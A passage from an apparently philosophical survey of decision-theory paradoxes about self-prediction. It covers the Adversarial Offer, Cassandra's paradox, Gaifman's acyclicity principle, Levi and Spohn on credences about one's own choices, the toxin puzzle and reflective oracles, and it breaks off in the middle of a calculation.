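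Some causal theorists don't think such sequences count against their theory. The blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses another two-stage problem in which a causal agent knowingly follows a worse sequence of acts than one it could identify. It argues that an agent should try to do as well as it can in its present situation, which the causal agent does at each stage. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept a similar defence for Newcomb's problem, where the agent stops influencing the opaque box once the predictor has observed the agent, so the agent can reasonably view the problem differently from that moment. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. In any case, the basic Adversarial Offer involves only one decision.

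### Can a causal agent avoid the loss?

The main defence is that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough to make the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this would be the most convincing reply if it were true, but the seller only has to predict slightly better than chance. The causal buyer always takes one of the two boxes, so a random guess is right half the time. If the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can profit by putting between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the box she expects him to leave. At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she puts in $2.10, the buyer still expects at least $1.05 for his $1, and she makes about five cents per sale on average.

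The buyer would therefore have to be completely unpredictable, and people rarely are. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that has reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has a deterministic program's source code can predict it perfectly. The buyer could make himself harder to predict by secretly tossing a coin, but orthodox causal decision theory never requires him to do so.

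A related reply is that the buyer may believe he is an exception and dismiss the seller's past successes as irrelevant to his own case. Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, attributes to Richard Jeffrey and Roy Sorensen the suggestion that a rational agent can refuse to accept that this kind of instability applies to her, even against strong empirical evidence. Raleigh objects with a case in which the subject can deduce the instability by reasoning alone, which leaves no empirical evidence to dismiss. The Simplified Adversarial Offer also blocks the reply, because its payoff refers directly to what the agent's program does and not to anyone's record of predicting it.

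Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, answers a similar objection by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, whose case includes a safe option. Solomon shows that causal decision theory favours the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Causal theorists can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of their theory, or reject the preference for the safe option on the grounds that risk aversion is irrational. The Adversarial Offer assumes a risk-neutral buyer, so applying the risk-averse version to it means rejecting that assumption. It also means turning down good bets. A causal buyer who thinks only one box holds $3, and that it is equally likely to be either, sees each purchase as an even chance of gaining $2 or losing $1. If he is cautious enough to decline that, he must also decline the same favourable bet on a fair coin.

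Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest more selective caution. The buyer could consider several probability distributions, including one on which B₁ is probably empty and one on which B₂ probably is, and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then decline both boxes but could still accept the coin bet, because he knows the coin's probabilities. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This seems the best of the repairs, although it gives up the standard assumption that an agent has a single credence in each state.

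One objection is that the seller has merely designed a problem to punish causal agents, and that any decision theory does badly in a problem that rewards people for using a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the causal buyer can walk away with his money and chooses not to. They call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory, and it is at least a serious one for agents that others can predict.

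### Cassandra's paradox

A prediction can also cause trouble when it affects only how far the agent trusts an adviser and no payoff depends on it. Gaifman illustrates this with Cassandra, the prophet of Greek legend whom nobody believed. In his modern version, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000 and promises to repay it with $500 interest. Eve is inclined to agree. Cassandra, known for predicting people's behaviour, warns her that Clive will probably break his promise. Cassandra also predicts that Eve will lend him the money anyway, and Eve hears about this prediction.

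Not lending has a utility of 0 for Eve. Gaifman gives these figures for lending:

| What Clive does | Eve's utility | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays with interest | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Repays without interest | 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Repays nothing | −16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Lending has an expected utility of 8.9 by Eve's probabilities and −3.3 by Cassandra's. Eve mixes the two sets of probabilities, giving Cassandra's a weight that depends on her record. The weight starts at 0.8, so lending is worth 0.2 × 8.9 + 0.8 × (−3.3) = −0.86 and Eve should decline. But Cassandra has predicted that Eve will lend, so declining would make the prediction false and lower Cassandra's weight to 0.7. Lending is then worth 0.3 × 8.9 + 0.7 × (−3.3) = +0.36, so Eve should lend. If she lends, the prediction comes true and Cassandra's weight rises above 0.8, so Eve should decline.

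The circle arises only if a single prediction can move Cassandra's weight across about 0.73, the point where lending breaks even. If her record were long enough that one failure lowered her weight only to 0.75, lending would still be worth −0.25 and Eve could decline. Gaifman's other version has a similar threshold. Eve follows the advice of anyone who has been right at least 80% of the time in five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart and lends. Cassandra has been right seven times out of eight. If Eve lends, Cassandra's record becomes eight out of nine, about 89%, so Eve should have taken her advice. If Eve declines, it becomes seven out of nine, about 78%, so Eve should have followed her heart.

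The paradox has the same structure as the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Declining is worth 0, and lending is worth +0.36 if Eve declines but less than −0.86 if she lends. An evidential agent assumes that she lends when she calculates the value of lending, so she declines.

Gaifman also thinks Eve should decline, but for a different reason. He argues that she can't use Cassandra's advice to guide her choice while using that choice as evidence of how reliable Cassandra is. Eve should therefore ignore the prediction about herself and keep Cassandra's weight at 0.8 while she deliberates. The failed prediction will count against Cassandra the next time Eve consults her.

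Evidential reasoning and Gaifman's rule can give different answers if the figures are slightly different. Suppose Cassandra's weight starts at 0.72 and would rise to 0.76 if Eve lent the money. Under Gaifman's rule, lending is worth about +0.12, so Eve should lend. An evidential agent values it at about −0.37 and declines. The two approaches differ on whether Eve can learn anything about Clive from her own choice.

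Gaifman pairs Cassandra with Jonah, an adviser who predicts that people *will* take his advice. Suppose Jonah advises Eve not to lend, and his weight would be 0.8 if she declined and 0.7 if she lent. Either choice would look right once she had made it. Gaifman compares Cassandra to the liar and Jonah to the truth-teller.

### The mean demon

In Sorensen's puzzle about two boxes and a bonus for taking box B, as quoted by Futility Closet, a "mean demon" has put $1,000 in the box that he predicted the chooser would not take. He predicts her choice without judging whether it is rational. The location of the prize seems to depend on which choice is rational because the chooser reasons that if B is the only rational choice, then she will take B, so the demon has predicted B and the money is in A.

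This reasoning starts with the chooser trusting herself to choose rationally. If she doubted that she would, she could not work out where the money was, even if she knew which choice was rational. Her self-trust therefore makes an offer that depends on a prediction very similar to one that depends on correctness.

The larger the bonus, the more accurate the demon has to be for the contradiction to arise. If he is right with probability q and the bonus is b dollars, a causal agent who is sure that she will take B values A at 1,000q dollars and B at 1,000(1 − q) + b dollars. She prefers A only if q is greater than 1/2 + b/2,000. For a $1 bonus, the demon only has to be slightly better than chance. For Sorensen's $900 bonus, he has to be right more than 95% of the time. If he is right 90% of the time, A is worth $900 to her and B is worth $1,000, so she can settle on B. An evidential agent takes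 B however accurate the demon is. Each box has the same chance of containing the prize given that she takes it, and B comes with the bonus.

A causal agent who faces a nearly perfect demon has no ratifiable option, but may still have a rational one. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986) argues for this using Death in Damascus, a case in which a man must choose between two cities and Death waits in the one where it expects him. The paper holds that deciding on an unratifiable option can be rational if the option that then looks better is also unratifiable. This would allow the agent to take B, since A looks better only until she decides to take it. It would also allow her to take A, so she needs another reason to prefer B, and the bonus is an obvious one.

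The cases affect the two decision theories differently:

| Case | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrational Man, factual reading | No consistent ranking | No consistent ranking |
| Simplified Adversarial Offer | Contradiction if it knows its program's output | Takes a₀ and gets 1/2 |
| Adversarial Offer | Buys a box and loses $0.25 on average | Declines |
| Cassandra's paradox | Goes in a circle if it updates on its own choice | Declines to lend |
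| Mean demon with a bonus | Goes in a circle if the demon is accurate enough | Takes B |

The evidential agent does better in every prediction-dependent case here, but evidential decision theory has its own problems. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Before seeing the contents, an evidential agent would pay to commit to taking one box, but after seeing them it takes both.

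### Is self-reference needed at all?

In all these cases, a loop leads from the agent's choice back to its reasons for choosing. *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) produces a similar difficulty without a loop. A supertask is an infinite series of acts completed in a finite time. One example is the button that the agent has infinitely many opportunities to press just after noon. The agent wins by pressing if it has never pressed before, and by not pressing if it has.

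Each prize depends only on earlier choices, which the agent can remember, and not on the present choice or what anyone believes about it. Causal and evidential agents therefore value the options the same way at every opportunity. But no agent can win every prize, so an agent that understands the rules cannot consistently believe that all its choices will be optimal.

Here the contradiction comes from an infinite series of opportunities instead of self-reference. If there were only a million opportunities, the agent could win every prize by pressing at the first and never again. The infinite series has no first opportunity. To win at any chosen million, the agent could still press once before the earliest of them and never again. It can therefore trust any finite number of its choices without contradiction, but not all of them.

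Bacon's other puzzle is an infinite game in which both players have a winning strategy. One strategy comes from the Axiom of Choice, the assumption in set theory that one can choose a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for choosing. The other uses a simple reversal rule. Since the players can't both win, they can't both carry out their strategies.

Bacon's puzzles count against the principle that if rationality requires each of several things, it requires all of them together. At each opportunity, rationality may require the agent to make the winning choice, but it can't require the agent to make it every time, because that is impossible.

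If an agent makes finitely many decisions, each among finitely many options, and the payoffs depend only on what has already happened, it can take the best option every time. Its belief that all its choices are optimal can then be true. That belief becomes inconsistent only if a payoff depends on the choice itself, on a prediction of the choice, or on whether the choice is correct. These puzzles therefore don't show that ordinary decisions could produce a contradiction without self-reference.

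## May an agent reason from facts about its own choice?

In the puzzles that contain a loop, the problem arises when an agent treats a fact about its own choice as a reason for choosing. Adam, for example, switches to one box because taking both would be rational. Gaifman proposes keeping such facts out of deliberation. He thinks this restriction follows from what it is to choose for a reason, rather than being a special fix for strange offers, and that the paradoxes only make it easier to notice.

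### The acyclicity principle

Gaifman starts from the logic of truth, where the conditions for a sentence's truth can be written as "'A' is true if p". His counterpart for choices is "I make A true, for reasons R". A describes something the agent can bring about, such as "Adam takes both boxes", and R is a sufficient reason for bringing it about.

Under the acyclicity principle, R may refer to A and to the other available options, but it may not refer, directly or indirectly, to the agent's choosing among them. The principle rules out only essential references, so a reason is acceptable if the agent can rephrase it to remove the reference. Gaifman also lets R refer to other people's choices and to the agent's own past and future choices.

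Gaifman argues directly for the principle by comparing two offers. If Mr. Z. promises $100 for making A true, the money is an ordinary reason to make A true. Suppose he instead promises $100 for *choosing* to make A true, and clamps to the agent's head a device that detects whether the choice is genuine. Gaifman thinks it is incoherent to ask the agent to produce the state of choosing A to satisfy the device, because nobody can try to have an intention just to have it. Similarly, a person can try not to hurt a friend, but trying not to hurt the friend *intentionally* is not a separate task.

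The principle resembles Bertrand Russell's theory of types, which blocks the liar and similar paradoxes by arranging propositions in levels and forbidding any proposition to refer to its own level. Gaifman also allows levels of reasons. For example, someone who finds it distasteful to think only about money may choose a decision rule using a higher norm, which applies to the rules below it but not to itself.

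Signalling is an exception. A woman might meet a friend at the airport, even if the friend needs no help, so that the friend will know she chose to come. Her reason involves her own choice, but only as something another person will believe. Gaifman thinks signalling to oneself is pointless, and that anyone who tries is acting like two people with the same payoffs.

### What Adam does under the principle

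Adam's first reason for taking both boxes is that $20 is more than $10. This reason refers only to the options, so the principle allows it.

Adam then considers the objection that if he chooses both boxes for that reason, his choice is rational, and he forfeits a bonus he could have had by taking one box. The objection refers to his choosing both boxes, and he can't rephrase it to avoid this, because the bonus depends on whether his choice is rational. The principle therefore excludes the objection. He has no other reason to take one box, so he takes both and earns $20.

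Gaifman observes that people who hear the puzzle usually go straight for the "irrational" single box and overlook the simple reason. By doing so they have already accepted the objection, and everything after it repeats the same circular reasoning.

The principle also rules out an argument by Douglas Hofstadter about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Gaifman's version, two players each get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and the other player gets 0. Hofstadter argued that two rational players must choose alike, so each should cooperate. Gaifman objects that each player infers from his own rationality what he will choose, then treats that as a reason to choose it. If the player keeps reasoning this way, he contradicts himself, because once he concludes that the other player will cooperate, he does better by defecting.

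### The theses of Levi and Spohn

Gaifman derives two older theses from his principle. Isaac Levi holds that an agent can't know what it will choose while it is still deliberating, because knowing this would end the deliberation. It also can't be certain that it won't take a particular option, since it would then no longer have that option. Wolfgang Spohn went further in 1977 and argued that an agent should not assign any probabilities to its own options. Levi came to agree, and his slogan for the view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

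An agent's reasons help produce its choice, so any informative estimate of how likely it is to choose A implicitly refers to the process of choosing. Under the acyclicity principle, such an estimate can't be one of the agent's reasons. The same is true of knowing the choice in advance, which is the extreme case of such an estimate.

An agent's other beliefs can also imply a probability for its own choice. Gaifman therefore requires the choice to be probabilistically independent of every event that the agent judges the choice to have no bearing on. Without this requirement, the agent's credences about the opaque box in Newcomb's problem can determine its credence about its choice. Suppose its credence that the box is full is 0.99 given that it takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both. If its overall credence that the box is full is 0.5, its credence that it will take one box must also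 be 0.5. If the overall credence is 0.8, the credence in taking one box must be about 0.81.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses the same fact about probabilities to argue that Newcomb's problem, in its usual form, is not a proper decision problem. Gaifman would take one box. He thinks enough evidence should convince the agent that its choice has a bearing on the contents, even though they are already in place, and then the independence requirement doesn't apply. So the acyclicity principle doesn't itself determine which events the agent should regard as unaffected by its choice.

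People seem to predict their own choices, and Gaifman explains this by separating a choice from its execution, as in his example of someone who calculates slowly and acts on a quicker friend's forecast. Likewise, a worker who can tell the sex of a chick at a glance has made one choice, to trust her ability, rather than a new choice for each chick. Someone who estimates how likely he is to accept a job has in effect left the decision to a "partner" who acts on inclination, and is forecasting what that partner will do.

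This makes the principle hard to refute. Whenever someone successfully predicts what he will do, Gaifman can reply that the real choice came earlier.

Levi and Spohn restrict only what the agent itself may predict. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers a bolder thesis about prediction in general: it is not always possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if the agent doesn't decide at random.

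### Is self-prediction incoherent or only useless?

In Levi's main argument, an agent prefers option a to option b, and someone offers it a bet that pays a prize if it chooses a. The agent can combine either option with taking or refusing the bet. Taking the bet and choosing a is profitable at any price below the prize, so the agent should be willing to pay up to the prize's full value. If betting rates measure credences, the agent must then be certain that it will choose a. But then b is not a serious possibility, so by Levi's standard b is not available. Only the best options would ever be available, and the principles of rational choice would rule nothing out. Levi therefore denies that the agent should have credences about what it will choose.

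Levi holds that a rational agent that assigns probabilities to its options must be certain that it will choose rationally. His thesis therefore conflicts with the self-trust assumption. An agent that trusts itself and knows that b is worse can infer that it will not choose b, but Levi requires it to treat b as a serious possibility until it has finished deliberating. So while it deliberates, it cannot both trust itself and know that b is worse.

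Rabinowicz objects that if an agent has any doubt that it will choose a, it may not want to pay the full value of the prize, since it cannot gain and might lose. He thinks the bet reveals the agent's credence only if the agent considers the bet separately from the choice between a and b. Levi replies that the agent controls both the bet and the choice, so there is no room for doubt. An agent that considers the bet separately is no longer deliberating about a and b, and Levi agrees that it may then predict what it will do.

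In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the inference from betting rates to credences. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he could win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake. The bet changes the probability of the event, so it can't measure how likely he thought the event was before the bet was offered. A bet on one's own choice has the same defect. This seems a better diagnosis than Levi's, since nobody would infer from the sleep example that people have no credences about falling asleep.

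Hájek also denies that a rational agent must be certain of its own rationality. Even an agent that is certain, he argues, may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then it can regard every option as possible. Levi might answer that an ideal, logically omniscient agent sees the best option immediately, but Hájek says such an agent doesn't deliberate at all. A rule about what to believe *during* deliberation therefore can't help this agent, but Gaifman's principle can, because it restricts which reasons may support a choice, however quickly the agent finds them.

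The ban also rules out credences about other things. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he is sure that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would commit him to the same credence that he will go to Iraq, so the ban forbids both. He would lose both credences when he began to deliberate and regain them when he finished, though beginning to deliberate gives him no evidence that could justify the change.

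A weaker ban avoids these problems by letting the agent have credences about its own choice but not use them. Levi himself says that they are coherent but "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Gaifman considers them harmless if they don't affect the deliberation. Hájek reports that Huw Price similarly proposes that the credences are "muted" while the agent deliberates. Hájek counts this as a retreat, since muted credences are still credences.

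Whether an agent's credences about its own acts are useless depends on its decision theory. Spohn thought they were, on the grounds that an agent needs to know only how good each act's results would be, not how likely it is to perform the act. This is correct for an evidential agent that can work directly with probabilities given each act. But, as Hájek points out, a causal agent needs these credences when its acts are correlated with facts that determine what those acts would cause. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, for example, a causal agent values a₁ at its credence that its own program chooses a₀, so it can't value a₁ if it may not use that credence.

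### When a choice is evidence about its own effects

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) argues that causal agents should use predictions of their own choices. In his example, from Andy Egan, a woman is deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. She knows that 30% of people like her have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with only 10% of those without it.

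At a credence of 0.3 that she has the lesion, shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But neither option is ratifiable. People with the lesion make up 75% of those who shoot, so if she becomes sure she will shoot, shooting is worth −5. They make up only 12.5% of those who refrain, so if she becomes sure she will refrain, shooting is worth 7.5.

Egan thinks causal decision theory tells her to shoot, and that this is a mistake. Joyce replies that she shouldn't yet act on the value of 4, because it depends on her thinking that she probably won't shoot and leaves out the evidence that she currently prefers to. He says an agent should act on its expected utilities only once they include all the available evidence about what its acts would cause, and only if they are consistent with its being confident that it will maximise expected utility. The second condition is close to the self-trust assumption.

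She meets both conditions when her credence in the lesion is 0.5. Each option is then worth 0, so whatever she does, she can trust herself to maximise, and Joyce thinks she may rationally choose either. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.4 if she holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot. It is 0.6 if she holds fixed how likely the lesion is given each act. Joyce doesn't settle which method is right.

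Under Gaifman's principle, if she judges that her choice has no bearing on the lesion, she keeps her credence at 0.3 and shoots, although people who shoot get −5 on average. Gaifman could instead treat the case like Newcomb's problem and have her infer from the statistics that her choice does have a bearing, in which case she would refrain. Because his principle allows either answer, it is less useful here than Joyce's method.

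Joyce's method doesn't help Adam, though. If Adam's credence that taking one box would earn the bonus were 0.1, and he were sure that taking both would not, each option would be worth $20. But believing that they are equally good rules out the bonus, so taking both boxes is better again. The shooter can keep believing that her options are equally good because the lesion doesn't depend on whether her choice is correct.

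### Reflexive decision graphs

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) reconsiders his own ban and gives two reasons to doubt it. An agent that adopts a strategy can predict how likely it is to perform each later act the strategy covers. People also know a great deal about themselves, and can predict that they will brush their teeth tonight as well as anyone else could.

In an ordinary decision graph, arrows show which acts and events influence which others, and no arrows lead into the agent's acts. Spohn's *reflexive* decision graphs add nodes for the agent's decision situations, meaning the beliefs and desires that lead it to form an intention. Each act has exactly one decision node as its direct cause. The agent is certain which decision situation it is in now and can assign probabilities to everything in the graph, including its acts.

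To choose, the agent removes the node for its present decision and any arrows into the acts that the decision settles. If the decision would also have affected something else, the reduced graph shows that thing as depending on the act.

Spohn applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check his intention, and he can keep the money even if he doesn't drink. If he decides at noon, he has no reason to drink, because the scan is already over. But if he decides before midnight and refuses to reconsider, his decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Removing the decision node leaves an arrow from the drinking to the earlier reading. This arrow reflects their common cause and doesn't mean that the drinking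 changes the past. In the reduced graph, drinking is the better option, so he forms the intention, wins the money and drinks.

The scanner is very similar to the device that Mr. Z. clamps to the agent's head, and Gaifman and Spohn disagree about what an agent can do when it faces one. Gaifman thinks nobody can coherently choose an act in order to be rewarded for choosing it. Spohn's agent does that, so if Spohn is right, the acyclicity principle costs the agent $10,000. Spohn also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. That requires the agent to have been committed to one box before it thought about the problem, which he concedes may be the weak part of his account.

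Spohn's original ban survives in a narrower form. The reduced graph contains no probabilities for the acts that the agent is now deciding on, and he argues that putting them back wouldn't change which act is best. The agent may still predict its later acts. For this, Spohn assumes that the agent believes it is rational and will stay rational, so it gives irrational acts a probability of zero. His model therefore includes the self-trust assumption. He also says he doesn't know what general rule should determine which acts are rational in a reflexive graph, and he thinks nobody does.

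The method finds no consistent set of probabilities for Adam's problem. Removing the decision node makes the bonus depend on which boxes he takes, so he needs the probability of the bonus given each option. But whichever option the graph ranks best, the other would earn the bonus and pay more. A reflexive graph can represent a scanner that detects which decision the agent has made, but Mr. Z. responds to whether the decision is correct.

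### Planning around future choices

An agent that could never predict its own choices would plan badly. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses Berislav Marušić's case of a person who is considering running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Vavova compares her with a second runner, who would certainly train but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But Vavova thinks the first runner would be mistaken to treat giving up like losing the lottery, because whether she gives up is up to her.

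Vavova thinks evidence about one's own likely failures, such as the runner's record, matters in deliberation, but differently from how it matters to a bookmaker. A smoker who ignores how hard it is to quit may try to quit without support and fail.

Gaifman's principle allows much of this, because the runner's training sessions are future choices when she decides whether to enter. Suppose that entering lowers her utility by 20 and finishing raises it by 50. If she trusts herself to train, entering is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If she uses her record, it is worth 0.3 × 50 − 20 = −5, and she should stay at home. Under the principle, she may use her record when deciding whether to enter, but on a training morning she must ignore her chance of staying in bed. This seems right, since expecting to stay in bed is not a reason to do so.

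The ban is harder to apply when present and future choices are linked. Hájek describes deciding between pizza and Chinese food while believing that he will make the same choice next Tuesday, because his reasons will be the same. A credence about next Tuesday's choice would then also be a credence about tonight's, so a strict ban excludes both. He loses fairly little, because he can still reason that if he has pizza tonight, he will have it next Tuesday, without estimating how likely he is to have pizza tonight.

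Levi also concludes that making a series of decisions is not equivalent to choosing once among complete plans, though decision theorists often treat the two as equivalent. An agent that makes the decisions one at a time can predict its later choices while it makes the first, but an agent that chooses a complete plan is deliberating about all of them and can't predict any. In the Adversarial Offer, the causal buyer that pays to cancel the sale relies on a prediction of its own later choice.

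### Does the ban solve the paradox?

Gaifman's ban applies only to Adam's reasons while he deliberates, so anyone may still state the paradox. Gaifman supports the ban with the argument about trying to have an intention, which doesn't rely on the paradox.

Still, the ban doesn't show that Adam's reasoning contains a false premise. He believes taking both boxes is better, and he knows Mr. Z. pays anyone who takes an option they believe is worse. An onlooker who knew these two facts would conclude that taking one box would get Adam $110. Gaifman says Adam can't draw this conclusion, but a logically omniscient agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. For such an agent, the ban can only prevent the conclusion from counting as a reason.

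This changes what it means for Adam to trust himself. If he takes both boxes while believing that one box would pay more, his choice is optimal only by the beliefs that count as reasons under the principle. The self-trust assumption is then safe in this narrower sense, but it is weaker than the one that led to the contradiction.

Under the narrower sense, Mr. Z. can also make a new promise, to pay $100 if Adam takes an option that his admissible reasons don't support. The contents of the boxes support taking both, so taking one seems to qualify. But if Adam may use this promise as a reason, his admissible reasons support taking one box, so taking one no longer qualifies and the same circle returns. Gaifman can exclude the new promise on the same grounds as the old one. He could also use levels, so that "admissible reasons" covers only the contents of the boxes and the new promise belongs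 to a higher level. Adam can then use the promise as a reason to take one box and collect $110.

Either reply tells Adam what to do, which is all the belief-relative version requires. Designers of a formal agent could try a similar exclusion by omitting from its axioms the rule that it maximises. But if "irrational" means "not optimal in fact", restricting Adam's reasons doesn't help. Even if he ignores the promise and takes both boxes, there is still no amount Mr. Z. could correctly pay him.

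## Does choosing at random remove the contradiction?

Adam goes in circles because he can work out what he is about to choose and then find a reason to choose something else. An agent that tossed a coin would not know its choice in advance, so it could not reason this way.

In a mixed choice, the agent assigns each option a probability and lets a random process select one. A mixed choice can be ratifiable even when no single option is. In Joyce's notation, A is ratifiable if U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A) for every alternative B, where U(B ‖ A) is the utility the agent expects to assign to B once it has irrevocably chosen A.

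In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because the man expects Death to be waiting in whichever one he picks. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* discusses William Harper's proposal to add mixed choices to such problems. Suppose the man tosses a fair coin whose result Death can't foresee, and he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. Each city then gives him an even chance of survival, and so does the coin, so once he has chosen to toss it, he has no reason to prefer either city.

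### A random program in the Simplified Adversarial Offer

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a₀ pays 1/2, and a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀. If the program chooses at random, the rule for a₁ is ambiguous because the payoff could depend on a separate run of the program, with fresh random numbers, or on the same run that makes the agent's choice.

Let q be the probability that the program chooses a₀. With a separate run, a₁ is worth q on average, so the agent earns

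q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × q = 1.5q − q².

If the payoff depends on the same run, a₁ always pays 0, because a run that takes a₁ has not chosen a₀. The agent then earns q/2. These formulas and the figures below are calculated from the rules of the offer, not taken from published results.

| q | Value of a₁ (separate run) | Earnings (separate run) | Earnings (same run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
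| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a separate run, the options tie at q = 0.5 and the contradiction disappears. The agent can know its own program and still believe that whichever option it takes is optimal. But it earns only 0.5, the same as it would earn by always taking a₀.

The agent earns most at q = 0.75, but this mixed choice isn't ratifiable for a causal agent. If the agent knows its q is 0.75, it values a₁ at 0.75 and would rather take a₁ outright, but then its q would no longer be 0.75. To earn 0.5625, the agent has to treat q itself as what it is choosing. Gaifman describes coin tosses this way, saying that the agent chooses to randomise and that following the coin only implements that choice. An evidential agent that chooses q this way picks 0.75, because it expects the separate run to use the same q.

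If the payoff depends on the same run, randomising only lowers it, and the agent does best by always taking a₀. So randomising helps only if nobody can foresee the result. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* points out that artificial agents can usually assume this safely. To predict the result, an adversary would need the program's source code, the exact state of the machine, and the exact content of any random input, such as a video stream. The paper still does not build its theory on this assumption, because one can imagine agents with no independent source of randomness.

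The paper also objects to *requiring* agents to randomise. When choices are repeated, an agent's regret is what the best single option would have earned minus what the agent earned. An agent with independent randomness can bring its average regret to zero, and some theorists treat this as a condition of rationality. But an agent with lower regret can earn less. In the table, regret is 0 at q = 0.5 and 0.75 − 0.5625 = 0.1875 at q = 0.75, where the agent earns more.

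The paper's own example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes the first option with probability p. The first option is worth 1/4 + p/2, and the second is always worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. An agent that always takes the second earns 1/4 and has no regret. A causal theorist could reply that the second option is never worse, but the example shows that the choice with the least regret can also be the one that earns the least.

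### Why a coin toss doesn't help Adam

Someone suggested to Gaifman that Adam should toss a coin, since he can't tell whether S1 (one box) or S2 (both boxes) is better. On this proposal, tossing is rational, so Adam gives up the bonus. Gaifman replies that the toss is a third option, S3. If choosing it is rational, it earns no bonus and is worth $15 on average, which is less than the $20 from S2. So S2 is again the only rational choice, and the contradiction returns.

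The coin doesn't remove the contradiction on the factual reading either, where "irrational" means "not optimal in fact". The proof that no labelling is consistent covers any finite list of options, so it still holds when S3 is added. The coin even makes the paradox easier to produce, because the bonus has to be at least as large as the gap between the best basic payoff and the next best, and S3 narrows that gap from $10 to $5. If Adam also has a device that takes both boxes 99% of the time, that option is worth $19.90, and a bonus of ten cents is enough.

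Mr. Z. could instead judge only the boxes Adam ends up taking, not how Adam chose them. But he would then need a verdict on S1 and one on S2, and the original table shows that no pair of verdicts is consistent.

Randomising works in the Simplified Adversarial Offer because q affects the value of a₁, so the right q makes the options tie. But Adam's bonus depends on a verdict, and his probability of taking one box doesn't affect that verdict. Even if the options did tie, the tie would cancel the bonus and make S2 better again. They could stay tied only if the verdict itself were random.

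### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how random answers can prevent this kind of contradiction. The paper starts with programs that try to predict each other, as in the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they don't. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running its code, neither program ever finishes. If both could predict correctly, the one about to lose would switch, making the other's prediction wrong.

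In computer science, an oracle is an idealised device that answers a program's questions, including questions that no ordinary program could answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. M must finish with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
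- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. When x is above 0.5, this probability is below 0.5, so the rules require the oracle always to answer no, which would make x = 0. When x is below 0.5, they require it always to answer yes, which would make x = 1. Only x = 0.5 is consistent, so the oracle resolves this version of the liar paradox by answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can follow the rules for all such questions at once.

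They then use the oracle to build a causal agent. Suppose the agent chooses between actions 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if the answer is no.

If this agent faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer with a separate run, and a₁ is action 1, the probability is (q + 0.5)/2. This equals 1/2 only when q = 0.5, so the oracle must make the agent choose a₀ exactly half the time. The agent avoids the contradiction but doesn't get the 0.5625 it could earn at q = 0.75. In effect, the agent treats the separate run as another player, so the outcome fits Fallenstein and colleagues' main result that such agents play a Nash equilibrium when they interact, meaning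 that each agent's mixed choice is optimal given what the others do.

### A random verdict for Adam

A judge that followed similar rules could decide whether Adam's options are optimal. The calculation below combines Gaifman's payoffs with the idea of a reflective oracle, and isn't taken from either paper.

Suppose the judge must call an option optimal if it is better than the other and not optimal if it is worse, but may decide at random if they tie. The options are valued before anyone knows the verdict. Neither option can be strictly better, because the original table already rules that out. If they tie, let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities that the judge calls S1 and S2 optimal. The options are then worth

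S1: 10 + 100(1 − r₁)

S2: 20 + 100(1 − r₂)

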